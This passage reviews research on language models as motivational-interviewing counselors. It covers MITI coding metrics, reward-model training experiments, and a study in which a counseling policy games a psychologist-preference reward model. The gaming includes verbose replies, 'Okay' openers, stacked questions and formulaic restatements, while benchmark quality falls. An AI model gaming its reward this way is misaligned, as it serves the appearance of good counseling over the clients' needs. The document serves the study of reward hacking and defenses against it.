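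The models weren't told to practice MI, so the conversations weren't MI sessions. The technical score rates how a counselor handles talk about a particular change, but these caregivers came to discuss bad news rather than a habit to change. The study included no human counselors, so it can't show that people would have done better. The word counts are its most reliable findings because they don't depend on a judge's opinion.

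In *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same problem in cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps clients question negative patterns of thinking. They had a model write new counselor replies to the clients' lines from 27 public sessions with human peer counselors. Three licensed psychologists judged both versions. The model followed the method more closely than the peer counselors, who sometimes drifted into small talk, but it lectured and imposed solutions more often, and its long replies dominated the conversation.

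In this design, adherence and collaboration moved in opposite directions even though adherence was not rewarded. The design was also somewhat unfair to the model because the clients' lines were responses to a human counselor. The clients couldn't react to what the model wrote, so it couldn't benefit from asking a good question.

### What real users said

Simulated clients can distort even a simple measure like the counselor's share of the words. Zeng and Nakano (2025), in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*, found that CAMI's simulated clients wrote about three times as many words per message as the real people in their own study. Running on GPT-4o, CAMI produced 35% of the words in its conversations, which would suggest excellent listening. If its clients had written a third as much and its replies had stayed the same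 length, its share would have been about 62%, higher than the counselor's share in the poor human sessions.

Zeng and Nakano also had human annotators recode 12 conversations with CAMI. R:Q was 0.46, close to the published 0.56, so the shortage of reflections is not just an error of the automated coder. But 18% of the counselor's sentences were confrontations or attempts to persuade without permission, while the published MI-consistent share of 97% allows at most 3%. Some of the gap may come from coding sentences rather than larger units, since a reply that advises and then asks an open question can be coded as MI-consistent when the whole reply gets one label. The rest may come from the small sample or from an automated coder that overcounts MI-consistent behavior.

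The main study recruited 192 people online to discuss a change they wanted to make. Each person typed at least 20 messages to one of several systems based on GPT-4o. These included MI-FS, which received five sample dialogues in its prompt, DIIR, and the researchers' own SGR-MI, which keeps a structured record of the client's goals and problems and uses it to decide what to ask or reflect next. Trained annotators coded every counselor sentence with the MITI's ten behavior codes and also counted the users' change talk. The table covers the sessions in which users could choose any topic.

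| Counselor | R:Q | %CR | Questions and reflections, share of sentences | Change talk per session | Change talk prompted by advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FS | 1.28 | 59% | 9% | 3.9 | 83% |
| DIIR | 1.43 | 47% | 31% | 2.0 | 45% |
| SGR-MI | 0.91 | 36% | 88% | 3.9 | 1% |
| Professionals | 1.51 | 70% | 59% | 31.5 | 1% |

MI-FS passed the MITI's "fair" threshold for R:Q and its "good" threshold for %CR, but only 9% of its sentences were questions or reflections, while 63% gave information, advised or confronted. Both scores are computed only from questions and reflections, so the other sentences don't affect them. SGR-MI mostly asked questions and reflected, and it never confronted the client or persuaded without permission, but it scored lower on both measures.

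Counting change talk also wouldn't have separated MI-FS from SGR-MI, because both averaged 3.9 statements per session. Most of these statements followed advice with MI-FS, as when a client agrees to try a suggestion, while almost all came without advice with SGR-MI, as they did with the professionals. On the technical account of MI, clients should find their own reasons for change, so the two kinds of statement may differ in value. A reward for change talk could instead train a policy to make suggestions that are easy to accept. The professionals' counts were much higher but aren't directly comparable, because their sessions were spoken and the others were typed.

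Even so, users reported feeling most motivated after talking to MI-FS. Zeng and Nakano interpret this as overreliance on AI, since users kept asking for advice and the system kept giving it. They cite earlier research in which people disliked systems that made them think harder, although such systems reduced overreliance. But users may simply have found the advice useful. The Stockholm patients, who had skilled human therapists, also wanted more advice. A single session with paid online participants and no follow-up can't show which explanation is right, or whether anyone changed their behavior.

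Another way to include the client's view is to predict it. In *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how users would perceive the quality of MI sessions and identified 17 behaviors that influenced the prediction. GPT-4 scored slightly lower than human therapists, with an odds ratio of 1.21 in the therapists' favor. If GPT-4 had a 50% chance of a high rating, a therapist would have about a 55% chance.

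GPT-4 handled advice better than the therapists, by about half a standard deviation, and a prompt tailored to MI reduced its inappropriate advice further. This may be compatible with the finding by Chiu and colleagues that GPT-4 gives too many solutions. They counted every solution, while Huang and colleagues were concerned mainly with advice that breaks MI's rules, such as advice the client hasn't asked for. A model can give a lot of advice and still ask permission first. The near-tie depends on predicted approval, a proxy that may reward the same qualities that made users prefer MI-FS.

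### Where the style may come from

Chiu and colleagues suggest that models give so many solutions because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters tend to prefer answers that solve the problem, and they usually judge one reply at a time, whereas a counselor's question may not prove useful until several turns later. If they are right, long, advice-heavy replies may themselves be a Goodhart effect, produced by a reward for general helpfulness rather than by a counseling code.

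None of these studies tested that explanation. Testing it would require coding the same model's replies before and after preference training, with the same prompt and clients. The style could also come from the text that models learn from, much of which answers questions, or from prompts that ask the model to help. We therefore can't tell from the length of a reply alone which reward produced it.

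The baseline also affects what a model would learn from a new reward. Suppose a model asks a question in all 20 of its replies and reflects in 10 of them, for an R:Q of 0.5. It can double the ratio, and earn the same reward, either by adding a reflection to the other 10 replies or by dropping the question from 10 replies. Dropping some questions might help a model that asks too many, but a reward based on R:Q wouldn't distinguish useful questions from the rest.

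Other scores, such as an MI-consistent share of 97%, leave little room to improve. The four gaming patterns (R:Q inflation, formulaic reflections, stock phrases and verbosity) also start from different levels, since prompted models are already verbose but rarely have a high R:Q. A developer who finds long replies after training can't attribute them to the reward without coding the untrained model's replies in the same way. A sharp fall in questions would be stronger evidence of the reward's effect, provided the prompt and the clients stayed the same.

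## Training experiments that reward reflections and counseling strategy

Finding a Goodhart effect requires training on the codes, which none of the baseline studies did. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that used MITI or MISC counts directly as a reinforcement-learning reward. The closest experiments use signals derived from the codes: a scorer trained on the MITI's reflection labels, agreement with the strategy a human counselor chose, and preferences based on a judge's MITI-style ratings. Other researchers reward empathy ratings from simulated users, which aren't process codes.

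### A scorer that ranks reflections

In *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024) trained T5-base, a small language model from 2020, to answer a client's message with a single reflection. Part of the reward came from PAIR, a scorer the same group had built to give counseling students feedback. PAIR takes the client's message and the reply and returns a score between 0 and 1.

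PAIR learned from 318 client messages, each with two complex reflections, one simple reflection and five replies that were not reflections. Experts wrote the reflections, while most of the non-reflections came from online workers whom the researchers had asked for advice. Training minimizes a loss that depends on the order of the scores:

L = max(0, m − (s_C − s_S)) + max(0, m − (s_S − s_N)) + max(0, 2m − (s_C − s_N))

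Here s_C, s_S and s_N are the scores of a complex reflection, a simple reflection and a non-reflection, and m is the required margin. Each term drops to zero once the better reply leads by at least m. For a client struggling to quit cocaine, the trained scorer gave the three replies scores of 0.82, 0.77 and 0.11. If m were 0.3, only the first term would be above zero, at 0.25, and further training would push the scores of the two reflections apart.

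The early version of PAIR ignored the client's words, so Min and colleagues paired good reflections with other clients' messages and trained PAIR to give these mismatched pairs low scores. On a test set that included such pairs, PAIR's correlation with the true labels rose from 0.51 to 0.74, but on ordinary pairs it fell from 0.87 to 0.72.

PAIR also gave low scores to most formulaic reflections of the simplest kind, in which the researchers added a stock opening to a non-reflection. It failed to score these low in only 3% of 315 cases, and it made the same error on 2% of long non-reflections. But the researchers chose these tests, and a policy in training will produce many other wordings. PAIR did worse on replies that students wrote for a course, scoring 24 of 79 non-reflections as simple reflections. The MI experts on the project worried more about PAIR underrating a student's good reflection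 than overrating a poor one, but overrating is the greater danger when the score is used as a reward.

### What DynaOpt changed

The policy also earned rewards for fluency and coherence. The fluency reward was higher when a language model assigned higher probabilities to the reply's words. The coherence reward came from a classifier trained to distinguish real pairs of client messages and replies from random pairs. A KL divergence penalty grew as the policy's word probabilities moved away from those of the starting model, which had learned from human reflections through supervised training. This penalty discourages the policy from drifting into unnatural text that scores well.

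At intervals during training, DynaOpt raises the weight of one of the three rewards or leaves all the weights unchanged, and it learns which choice improves the total most. A variant, C-DynaOpt, also bases the choice on the current weights and scores. Min and colleagues compared both methods against equal weighting and against Round and DORB, which optimize one reward at a time. The table gives the average change from the supervised model over five runs.

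| Method | Reflection | Fluency | Coherence | Edit rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaOpt | +7.8% | +7.0% | +5.0% | −4.9% | −0.6% |
| C-DynaOpt | +6.1% | +8.7% | +5.0% | −5.8% | −0.5% |
| Equal weights | +4.5% | +8.1% | +5.4% | −6.3% | −0.2% |
| DORB | −3.0% | +9.5% | +5.4% | −7.0% | −0.1% |
| Round | −5.0% | +11.4% | +5.5% | −8.8% | −0.2% |

PAIR supplied both the reward and the measurement, so DynaOpt's 7.8% gain in reflection score isn't independent evidence of better reflections. The edit rate measures how far a reply departs from the client's own words, so its 4.9% drop means more copying. Diversity, which measures the variety of word pairs in the replies, also fell. Both drops are small, but they are what one would expect from a policy learning to write formulaic reflections.

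However, the reflection reward may not have caused the copying. Copying increased most under Round and DORB, which lowered the reflection score and raised fluency the most. It increased least under DynaOpt, which had the largest gain in reflection and the smallest in fluency. Repeating the client's words may be an easy way to write predictable, relevant text. No run used the reflection reward alone, so the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other rewards.

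### What the experts saw

Two MI experts rated a random sample of 100 replies from four of the trained models, giving 0 for a non-reflection, 1 for a simple reflection and 2 for a complex one. When their ratings were rescaled to 0–100, DynaOpt averaged 32.1, compared with an average PAIR score of 73.5 for the same training run.

The 41-point difference doesn't measure how much PAIR overrated the replies. On the experts' scale, a simple reflection is worth 50. PAIR was trained only to score better replies a certain distance above worse ones, so its scores have no fixed meaning. It gave the simple reflection in the cocaine example the equivalent of 77. If every reply were a simple reflection, the experts' average would be 50 and PAIR's might be close to 77, even if they agreed about every reply.

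The averages nevertheless suggest some disagreement between PAIR and the experts. An expert average of 32.1 means that at least 36% of the replies were non-reflections. If exactly 36% were, and PAIR gave the other replies about 0.8, it must have given the non-reflections about 0.6 to reach its overall average of 0.735. That is well within the range it normally gives simple reflections. This estimate is rough because the experts rated only a sample, but PAIR probably overrated many replies.

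Training may not have caused this overrating, since PAIR might have overrated the supervised model's replies just as much. No expert rated that model, so the study doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made the reflections better or worse. The experts broadly agreed with PAIR on how the trained models ranked. Like PAIR, they rated DORB lowest on reflection, at 25.3, with equal weights next at 28.3 and the two versions of DynaOpt highest. The fluency reward matched the experts' ratings less well. DORB had the highest automatic fluency score of the four models but the lowest fluency rating from the experts, though this reversal could easily be due to chance in a comparison of four models from a single run.

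Counting reflections would not reveal the error in one of the sample replies. A teenager writes that they want a way out, that the whole family needs therapy, and that their parents refuse to do anything. The model trained with equal weights answers, "Your parents are telling you that family therapy is needed for your entire family," which attributes the teenager's view to the parents who reject it. DORB's reply also reverses the roles, describing the parents as fed up with the family's lack of action.

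The scorers had little chance to learn that reflections with the roles swapped are wrong. To create bad examples for both PAIR and the coherence classifier, the researchers paired replies with a different client's message, usually on another topic. A reflection with the roles swapped still mentions the right people and the right problem, so it looks like a good match. A developer could add such reflections to the scorer's training data as bad examples.

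C-DynaOpt avoids the mistake with "You're questioning if there's any way you can get out of this situation." This is accurate but only restates the teenager's question. The human expert's complex reflection names the teenager's frustration and the parents' reluctance. One message can't show how often each model makes such errors, and a model as small as T5-base may have made them before reinforcement learning too.

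### Rewarding the counselor's reasoning

*MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to the reasoning behind a reply instead of the reply. A small Llama 3 model, also called MIThinker, writes a private thought about the client before each turn. A larger model that the training doesn't change, either GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, reads the thought and writes the reply.

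Counselors rarely record their thoughts, so the researchers asked a language model what the counselor might have been thinking before each reply in 110 good sessions from AnnoMI, the set of annotated transcripts also used to test CAMI. A thought counted as good if it helped GPT-4o write a reply closer to the counselor's real one than it did without the thought. The model revised thoughts that failed this test up to five times. This produced about 31,000 thoughts, each with a judgment of the client's belief, desire, intention, emotion and trust, and a choice among eight strategies such as an open question, a complex reflection or advice.

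MIThinker first learned to imitate these thoughts through supervised training. Reinforcement learning then used group relative policy optimization with the sum of three rewards:

- **Format** gives 1 point if the thought contains all the required parts and 0 otherwise.
- **Alignment** gives one sixth of a point for each of six items that match the reconstructed thought, namely the five judgments about the client and the choice of strategy.
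- **Reasonableness** gives between 0 and 1 point, according to a general reward model trained on human preferences.

The strategy, the only item that corresponds to a counselor code, is worth at most one eighteenth of the total reward. Its influence can be larger because the format reward cancels out when every thought in a group has the right format. A thought that matches the counselor's strategy then gains 0.17 points over one that doesn't, but it still gets a lower total reward if the reward model scores it 0.2 points lower for reasonableness.

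Yang and colleagues tested the system on clients played by GPT-4o and coded the replies with a classifier that was just over 70% accurate.

| Counselor | R:Q | Open questions | %CR | MI-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, high-quality sessions | 1.28 | 52.1% | 51.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, plain prompt | 0.32 | 82.7% | 12.7% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, supervised MIThinker | 1.04 | 87.8% | 75.7% | 87.1% |
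| Llama 3 70B, after reinforcement learning | 1.13 | 74.8% | 66.6% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.28 | 91.7% | 18.9% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o, supervised MIThinker | 1.11 | 82.3% | 74.1% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o, after reinforcement learning | 1.17 | 72.1% | 63.1% | 94.7% |

In both larger models, reinforcement learning raised R:Q and lowered open questions and %CR, bringing all three closer to the levels in good human sessions. A policy gaming the codes would probably have raised %CR further, so this result is evidence that training on counseling labels doesn't inevitably inflate the scores. A developer who treated a higher %CR as better would have recorded the drop in %CR as a loss.

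MIThinker's ratio of reflections to questions (R:Q) probably rose mostly because the model imitated good sessions. About nine tenths of the rise came before reinforcement learning, while the model was learning to copy reconstructed thoughts. The alignment reward also encourages imitation, because it gives credit for matching the human counselor's strategy. A policy that always reflected would lose that credit wherever the counselor had asked a question, so it gains nothing on this reward by reflecting more than good counselors do. A reward for R:Q, by contrast, would keep increasing as the model reflected more and asked fewer questions.

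Rewarding a model for matching human counselors' choices can still distort its behavior. Suppose that in one type of situation, counselors ask an open question 50% of the time, reflect 30% of the time and give information 20% of the time. A policy that picks strategies at random in these proportions matches the human choice 38% of the time, while one that always asks a question matches it 50% of the time. The reward therefore favors the most common strategy over a natural mix. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues found that the trained system still relied too much on certain strategies, with a bias score of 1.58, where 1.0 would be balanced.

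A developer could test the imitation explanation by repeating the training on AnnoMI's 23 poor sessions, where R:Q averages 0.34. If R:Q fell toward that level, the quality of the examples would explain the result. If it rose anyway, something else in the training, perhaps the general reward model, must be raising it.

The other measures are less encouraging. The MI-consistent share was already above the human level before reinforcement learning, which raised it further. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the system 0.8 to 1.1 points below the good human sessions on each of the four global MITI scales, and reinforcement learning raised these ratings by no more than 0.11. The system was thus rated lower than good counselors even though its counts resembled theirs. Experts also scored whole sessions, but not those of the supervised version, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of reinforcement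 learning.

### How hard each experiment optimized

Training raised the scores only slightly in both experiments. DynaOpt raised its reflection score by 7.8%, and reinforcement learning raised MIThinker's R:Q by 5% to 9%. A Goodhart effect may not appear after so little optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures optimization by the policy's distance from its starting model, and finds that true quality often rises at first and falls only as the policy moves further away. Min and colleagues report neither the number of training steps nor the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it is hard to tell whether DynaOpt stopped before quality would start to fall.

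In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) deliberately varied this distance. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on AnnoMI conversations at points where the client had just voiced sustain talk. A language-model judge rated possible replies from 0 to 3 on two scales based on the MITI. Goal persistence measures how well the reply keeps the conversation on the change the client is considering, and relational attunement measures how well it reflects the client's position and respects their autonomy.

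The researchers then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The preferred replies scored high on both scales. In the main experiment, the rejected replies were confrontations. A model from another company judged each trained model's replies against those of its starting model. A win rate of 0.5 means that neither did better.

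Goal persistence fell below 0.5 in all nine runs, to an average of 0.38 to 0.40 on each model. Attunement rose to 0.61 and 0.55 on two models and stayed near 0.5 on the third. The preferred replies were also strong on persistence, so the examples didn't favor giving it up. But confrontational replies tend to be the ones that press for change, so a model penalized for confrontation can easily avoid it by pressing less. When one client insists that five or six beers spread over an evening aren't many, the starting model points out that this can still be binge drinking, while the trained model says, "That's a good point," and drops the concern.

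A setting called β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting model, with lower values allowing it to move further. On Qwen3-8B, persistence fell and attunement rose as the limit loosened:

| β | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

A developer who tracked only attunement would choose the last row, where persistence is worst. Chen and colleagues ran the two lower settings only once each, so the exact figures may differ in repeat runs, but the difference between the first and last rows is large.

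Training can also appear successful without changing a model's behavior. When the rejected replies came only from a script, the model learned to prefer the right reply in about 80% of pairs, but its own replies stayed the same because it had only become less likely to write things it never wrote anyway. Its replies changed only when the researchers used the model's own failures as the rejected examples. A developer who finds no gaming after training may first want to check whether the model's behavior changed at all.

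The loss of persistence may not mean the counseling got worse. Three coders with counseling training agreed on persistence ratings only slightly better than chance, and real counselors scored higher on persistence in poor sessions than in good ones (1.95 against 1.66). The study also judged single replies, with no client to respond. But attunement could rise without a clear loss of persistence. Telling the untrained Qwen3-8B to roll with resistance raised attunement to 0.81, while persistence fell to 0.45, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

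## A training experiment that rewarded psychologists' preferences

The clearest demonstration of reward hacking in counseling so far is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, an October 2026 study by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues at Sword Health, a digital health company. They trained a counseling model for much longer than light fine-tuning would take. The reward came from a model that predicts which of two replies a clinical psychologist would prefer. Because the reward was not a MITI code, the study can't show what rewarding R:Q or %CR would do.

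The mechanism in this experiment applies to training on MITI codes better than the details do. Like an automated MITI coder, the reward model learned from human judgments, scores each reply and makes mistakes that a policy can exploit. Some of the habits it encouraged would also earn credit under the MITI. But how fast the policy went wrong and which habits it picked up depend on this particular reward model.

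### How the experiment worked

The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(psychologist prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the model predicts a 73% chance that a psychologist prefers A. A half-point lead gives 62%. The model learned from about 30,000 preference pairs, and it scored the preferred reply higher in 78% of test pairs. Some of its errors may reflect disagreement among the psychologists, since Jafari and colleagues found that even psychiatrists with a shared rubric disagree.

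The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters that the researchers had already fine-tuned on clinical material. At each training step, it received 32 real conversations, each cut off after a client's message, and wrote 16 possible next replies to each. Training ran for 200 steps and produced about 102,000 scored replies. The algorithm was a form of group relative policy optimization that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores. This kept it from amplifying small differences in score, but the policy still learned to game the reward.

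To test whether the counseling improved, the researchers used MindEval, a benchmark that the policy was not trained on. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025), also at Sword Health, developed it with clinical psychologists. One language model plays a patient with a detailed life story, the model under test plays the clinician, and a third model reads the whole conversation and rates it from 1 to 6 on five scales. Four cover clinical competence, professional conduct, understanding of the patient and the working relationship. The fifth, AI-specific communication quality, covers faults typical of language models, such as repeated phrases, templated replies, heavy hedging and empty validation like "Thanks for sharing".

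MindEval is a general measure of mental health support and doesn't test fidelity to MI. Baldo and colleagues ran it on 50 patient profiles, with ten turns per conversation, at many points during training.

### The reward rose while the benchmark fell

When the policy trained on the reward model alone, its reward kept rising until the end of training, but its MindEval score peaked early at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The table compares the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) with the average over the last 50 steps. The last column gives the same average for a second run, which added penalties to the reward.

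| MindEval scale | Reward model only, best checkpoint | Reward model only, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
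| Average | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

Communication quality fell by 0.77, slightly more than the combined drop on the other four scales. The policy's wording had become formulaic. The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, over 90% of replies had at least one fault from a list of 20, and the average reply had more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start.

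A psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to object to one that begins with "Okay." Beginning most replies that way is a fault, but a score for a single reply doesn't measure how often the policy uses the same opening in others.

The lower ratings for competence and alliance may partly reflect a penalty for long replies, not a poorer understanding of patients. Baldo and colleagues used a version of the MindEval judge that lowers the ratings on all five scales if more than a tenth of the clinician's turns are longer than four sentences, and the policy's replies had grown longer. When Pombal and colleagues introduced this rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 3.83 to 3.21, about twice the decline in the training run. When instructed to keep its turns short, it scored 3.69 under the same rule. Long replies are still a fault in counseling, and one psychologist in the MindEval study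 reported having to reread them several times.

Picking the best checkpoint also exaggerates the decline a little, because each checkpoint's score is noisy and the highest of several noisy scores is probably too high by chance.

### Sorting the 20 flaws

The list of flaws came from GLM 5.2, a language model that read samples of the policy's replies throughout the run with penalties. It was asked to find faults in the replies that the reward model scored above their group's average. Its instructions named length inflation, stacked questions and formulaic openers and closers as typical examples, so it is no surprise that these appear on the list. The near-tripling of flaws per reply in the run without penalties is better evidence that the reward encouraged them.

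The table sorts the flaws by the four gaming patterns that the MITI's rules allow. Most of the flaws also lengthen the reply, so several could go in more than one row.

| Pattern | Flaws | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| R:Q inflation | 0 | – |
| Formulaic reflections | 3 | Restated the client's words for three or more sentences before a question; mirrored them in dense, clinical language; announced insights the client had not reached |
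| Stock phrases | 3 | Put a disclaimer before an observation; wrapped a question in polite qualifiers; offered a menu of two or more options |
| Verbosity | 8 | Taught without being asked (five versions); stacked questions; buried a question in hypotheticals; gave long lists of detailed instructions |
| None of the four | 6 | Opened with filler such as "Okay, so"; commented on the conversation itself; turned to the future when the client was talking about the present; strung clauses together with dashes; reassured the client about effort or about getting an exercise right (two versions) |

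A MITI coder would count much of the second row as reflections, some of them complex. Hedges in the third row, such as "if you're up for it", sound like requests for permission, but a coder might not give them a Seeking Collaboration code.

The policy did not inflate R:Q, as one would expect from a reward that gives no credit for avoiding questions. Instead, it asked several questions at once. A developer who monitored only the MITI's summary scores could miss both the extra questions and the unrequested teaching, because neither would lower those scores.

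Nobody could have predicted the dashes or the "Okay" from the MITI manual, because they come from accidental preferences the reward model learned from its training pairs. A classifier trained on MITI codes would also have accidental preferences, and a developer who looked only for the four patterns would miss them.

### Two replies to the same client

One of the paper's sample conversations shows how the flaws combine. A client is trying to be more patient with someone whose habits irritate them. The counselor asks whether the irritation took over or the client managed to pause before reacting, and the client answers, "Kinda took over".

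The policy trained on the reward model alone answers these three words with a reply of about 210 words. It opens with "Okay — so here's what I'm hearing" and spends a paragraph recapping the client's intention for the week, the habits that set them off and the moment when the pause failed. It praises them for noticing the irritation build. It then brings up a family brunch that morning, asks for one small thing they could try, suggests three techniques with key phrases in bold, and ends with a second question about what would feel workable.

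The policy trained with penalties produces a 32-word reply that includes "Got it" and a question about what the client did, said or felt as the irritation built up.

The long reply has at least five of the listed flaws: the filler opener, the restatement, the turn to the future, the stacked questions and the menu of options. It also turns to brunch plans before establishing what happened the night before. The short reply includes a question about that night, but it has some of the same flaws, since "Got it" is filler and the question comes in two versions.

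The long reply would score higher on the MITI's R:Q. Under the one-per-reply limit, it has one reflection and one question, for an R:Q of 1, while the short reply has a question and no reflection, for an R:Q of 0. A coder might mark the three suggestions as Persuade, but that code doesn't affect the ratio. If a developer rewarded R:Q here, training would push the policy toward the long reply, which has more of the listed flaws.

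Some clients might prefer the long reply too, because it gives them something to try that morning.

### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and subtracts points for flaws as they appear. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 groups, and may propose a new penalty. It has to find the flaw in at least two groups. A second check discards proposals that duplicate an existing penalty. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every reply in training against the current list. The reward becomes:

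reward = r − 0.5 × (number of listed flaws in the reply)

In a made-up example, the reward model gives a long reply 2.0 and a short one 1.2. The long reply has three listed flaws, and the penalties lower its reward to 0.5. The short reply has none, so its reward stays at 1.2 and training now favors it. Each penalty stays on the list until no sampled reply triggers it.

The policy trained with penalties peaked at 3.92 on MindEval and ended at 3.80, compared with 3.37 without penalties. It lost little of the original reward, averaging 0.92 from the reward model near the end, compared with 1.00 in the other run. Responses opening with "Okay" became more common, as they had before, until a penalty specifically targeted them.

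In this form, the remedy can address a habit only after the policy has started to show it, because GLM 5.2 can't describe it earlier. New habits also kept appearing, and six of the 20 penalties were added in the last 50 steps. The most common flaws persisted at low rates to the end.

Several of the penalties also overlap, despite the check for duplicates. Five of them concern unrequested explanations, so a single explanation could trigger all five and lower a reply's score by 2.5 points. That is enough to cancel the lead of a reply that, by the reward model's formula, psychologists would prefer 92% of the time. This could teach a policy to withhold information that a client needs but hasn't asked for. For example, a heavy drinker who says he will stop tomorrow may not know to ask about withdrawal.

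The penalized policy had fewer than two listed flaws per reply, while the other had more than four. This difference is weaker evidence for the remedy than it seems, because the penalized policy was trained to avoid exactly these flaws, as judged by the same model that later counted them. The MindEval scores are a fairer test because neither reward included them.

### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

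Training on longer conversations might prevent the problem if it came from scoring replies in isolation. The reward model's input would then include the policy's earlier replies, so it could give a lower score to an "Okay" that followed three others. Baldo and colleagues tested this using DeepSeek 4.1 Flash as a simulated client. The policy wrote up to four replies per conversation, and its reward was their average score.

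The policy exploited this version too when trained with the reward model alone. Its MindEval score again rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing. With penalties, the MindEval score stayed high. GLM 5.2 listed 13 flaws in the longer conversations. As before, these included several questions asked at once and menus of options, along with inflated praise, numbered plans and a routine closing question about whether there was anything else to discuss.

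Averaging four reply scores doesn't assess the conversation as a whole, so this result doesn't rule out that a reward for whole sessions would work better. In this setting, a conversation also lost points only once for each kind of flaw, however many replies contained it, so a policy that stacked questions in its first reply could do so in the next three without losing more points.

A developer might instead correct the reward model. The researchers built about 15,000 new pairs from replies the policy had written during training. In each pair, the preferred reply had a high score from the original reward model and none of the listed flaws, while the rejected reply had at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000, retrained the reward model and trained a fresh policy.

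The new reward model was no harder to game. MindEval scores rose and then fell as the reward increased, and adding penalties again improved the result. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. Accuracy on such pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model resists gaming once a policy is optimized against it.

Baldo and colleagues describe the flaws found in this run as mostly different from the first set, and some clearly are. One was excessive brevity, in which the policy closed a conversation with a single word or fragment such as "Night." The new pairs had taught the reward model to reject padding, which may have made very short replies score well. The policy also asked what a client had noticed during an exercise they hadn't yet done, and asked abstract questions about what was "showing up" for them.

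But at least five of the 15 flaws closely match earlier ones. Stacked questions, long restatements before a question, and lectures on why a topic matters all reappeared under the same names. The retraining seems to have removed some of the old flaws and left others in place. Similarly, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues report in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still showed biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence despite earlier work on these problems.

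The retrained reward model no longer reflected only psychologists' preferences, because a third of its enlarged training set came from a language model's judgments about flaws. If some of those judgments were wrong, the reward model learned the mistakes.

### How far the evidence goes

No psychologist compared the trained policies' replies. The claim that quality fell rests on MindEval, in which a language model rates conversations with a simulated patient. Psychologists who worked on MindEval found that its simulated patients shared too openly and accepted suggestions too readily. Real clients might lose patience with 210-word replies sooner than simulated ones, in which case the benchmark understates the harm. Or they might like the long replies, as users liked the advice-heavy system that Zeng and Nakano tested. The benchmark leaves out patients at imminent risk of harming themselves,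 so the study does not show how the reward affected safety.

The MindEval judge agrees with psychologists only moderately. Pombal and colleagues had four psychologists rate conversations in which different models treated the same patient. The judge ranked two models in the same order as the psychologists' average ratings 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Pairs of psychologists agreed between 53% and 76% of the time, so the judge was about as consistent with them as they were with one another. The judge's agreement with the psychologists' average was higher, at 73%, on AI-specific communication, the scale that dropped most in the training run.

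Those figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benchmark's usual judge. To save money, Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2 as both patient and judge, although it had also written the penalties. A model that writes a penalty for a habit will probably also give lower scores for that habit when judging, which favors the penalized policy. The researchers therefore had two other models rate the same conversations.

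| Judge | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, final | With penalties, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 4.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.36 | 4.06 |

All three judges' scores showed the decline, and all three judges rated the penalized policy higher at the end. This makes it unlikely that GLM 5.2's double role produced the result. Their agreement doesn't replace human evaluation, because the judges shared a rubric and the same simulated patients. Pombal also notes in *Inside MindEval* that model judges agree more with one another than with psychologists, and advises against relying on a single judge.

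GLM 5.2's double role matters less for the reward hacking result, because the policy that declined was trained without any penalties. The study reports only one main run of each kind, but the same rise and fall appeared in the longer conversations and with the retrained reward model. It also appeared in creative writing, where the researchers used a public reward model and a different benchmark. The score there fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

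Sword Health has a commercial interest in the subject. Sword Health (2026) reports results for members of the company's own mental health program, Sword Mind, and three of the study's authors also helped create MindEval. These ties are more of a reason to be cautious about the reported remedy than about the reported failure, since a company gains little by showing that its own reward model is easy to game.

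The reward model and the counseling conversations are private, so the cause of the failure is unclear. The psychologists may have preferred replies with long restatements when they saw them one at a time. Or they may have preferred other qualities that tended to occur in longer replies, and the reward model learned to reward length instead. In the first case, the developer would have to ask psychologists a different question, for example about whole sessions. In the second, more varied pairs of replies might help. An easy way to check whether psychologists' preferences match the reward model's scores or the benchmark's would be to show them replies from the best checkpoint and the final one, without saying which is which.

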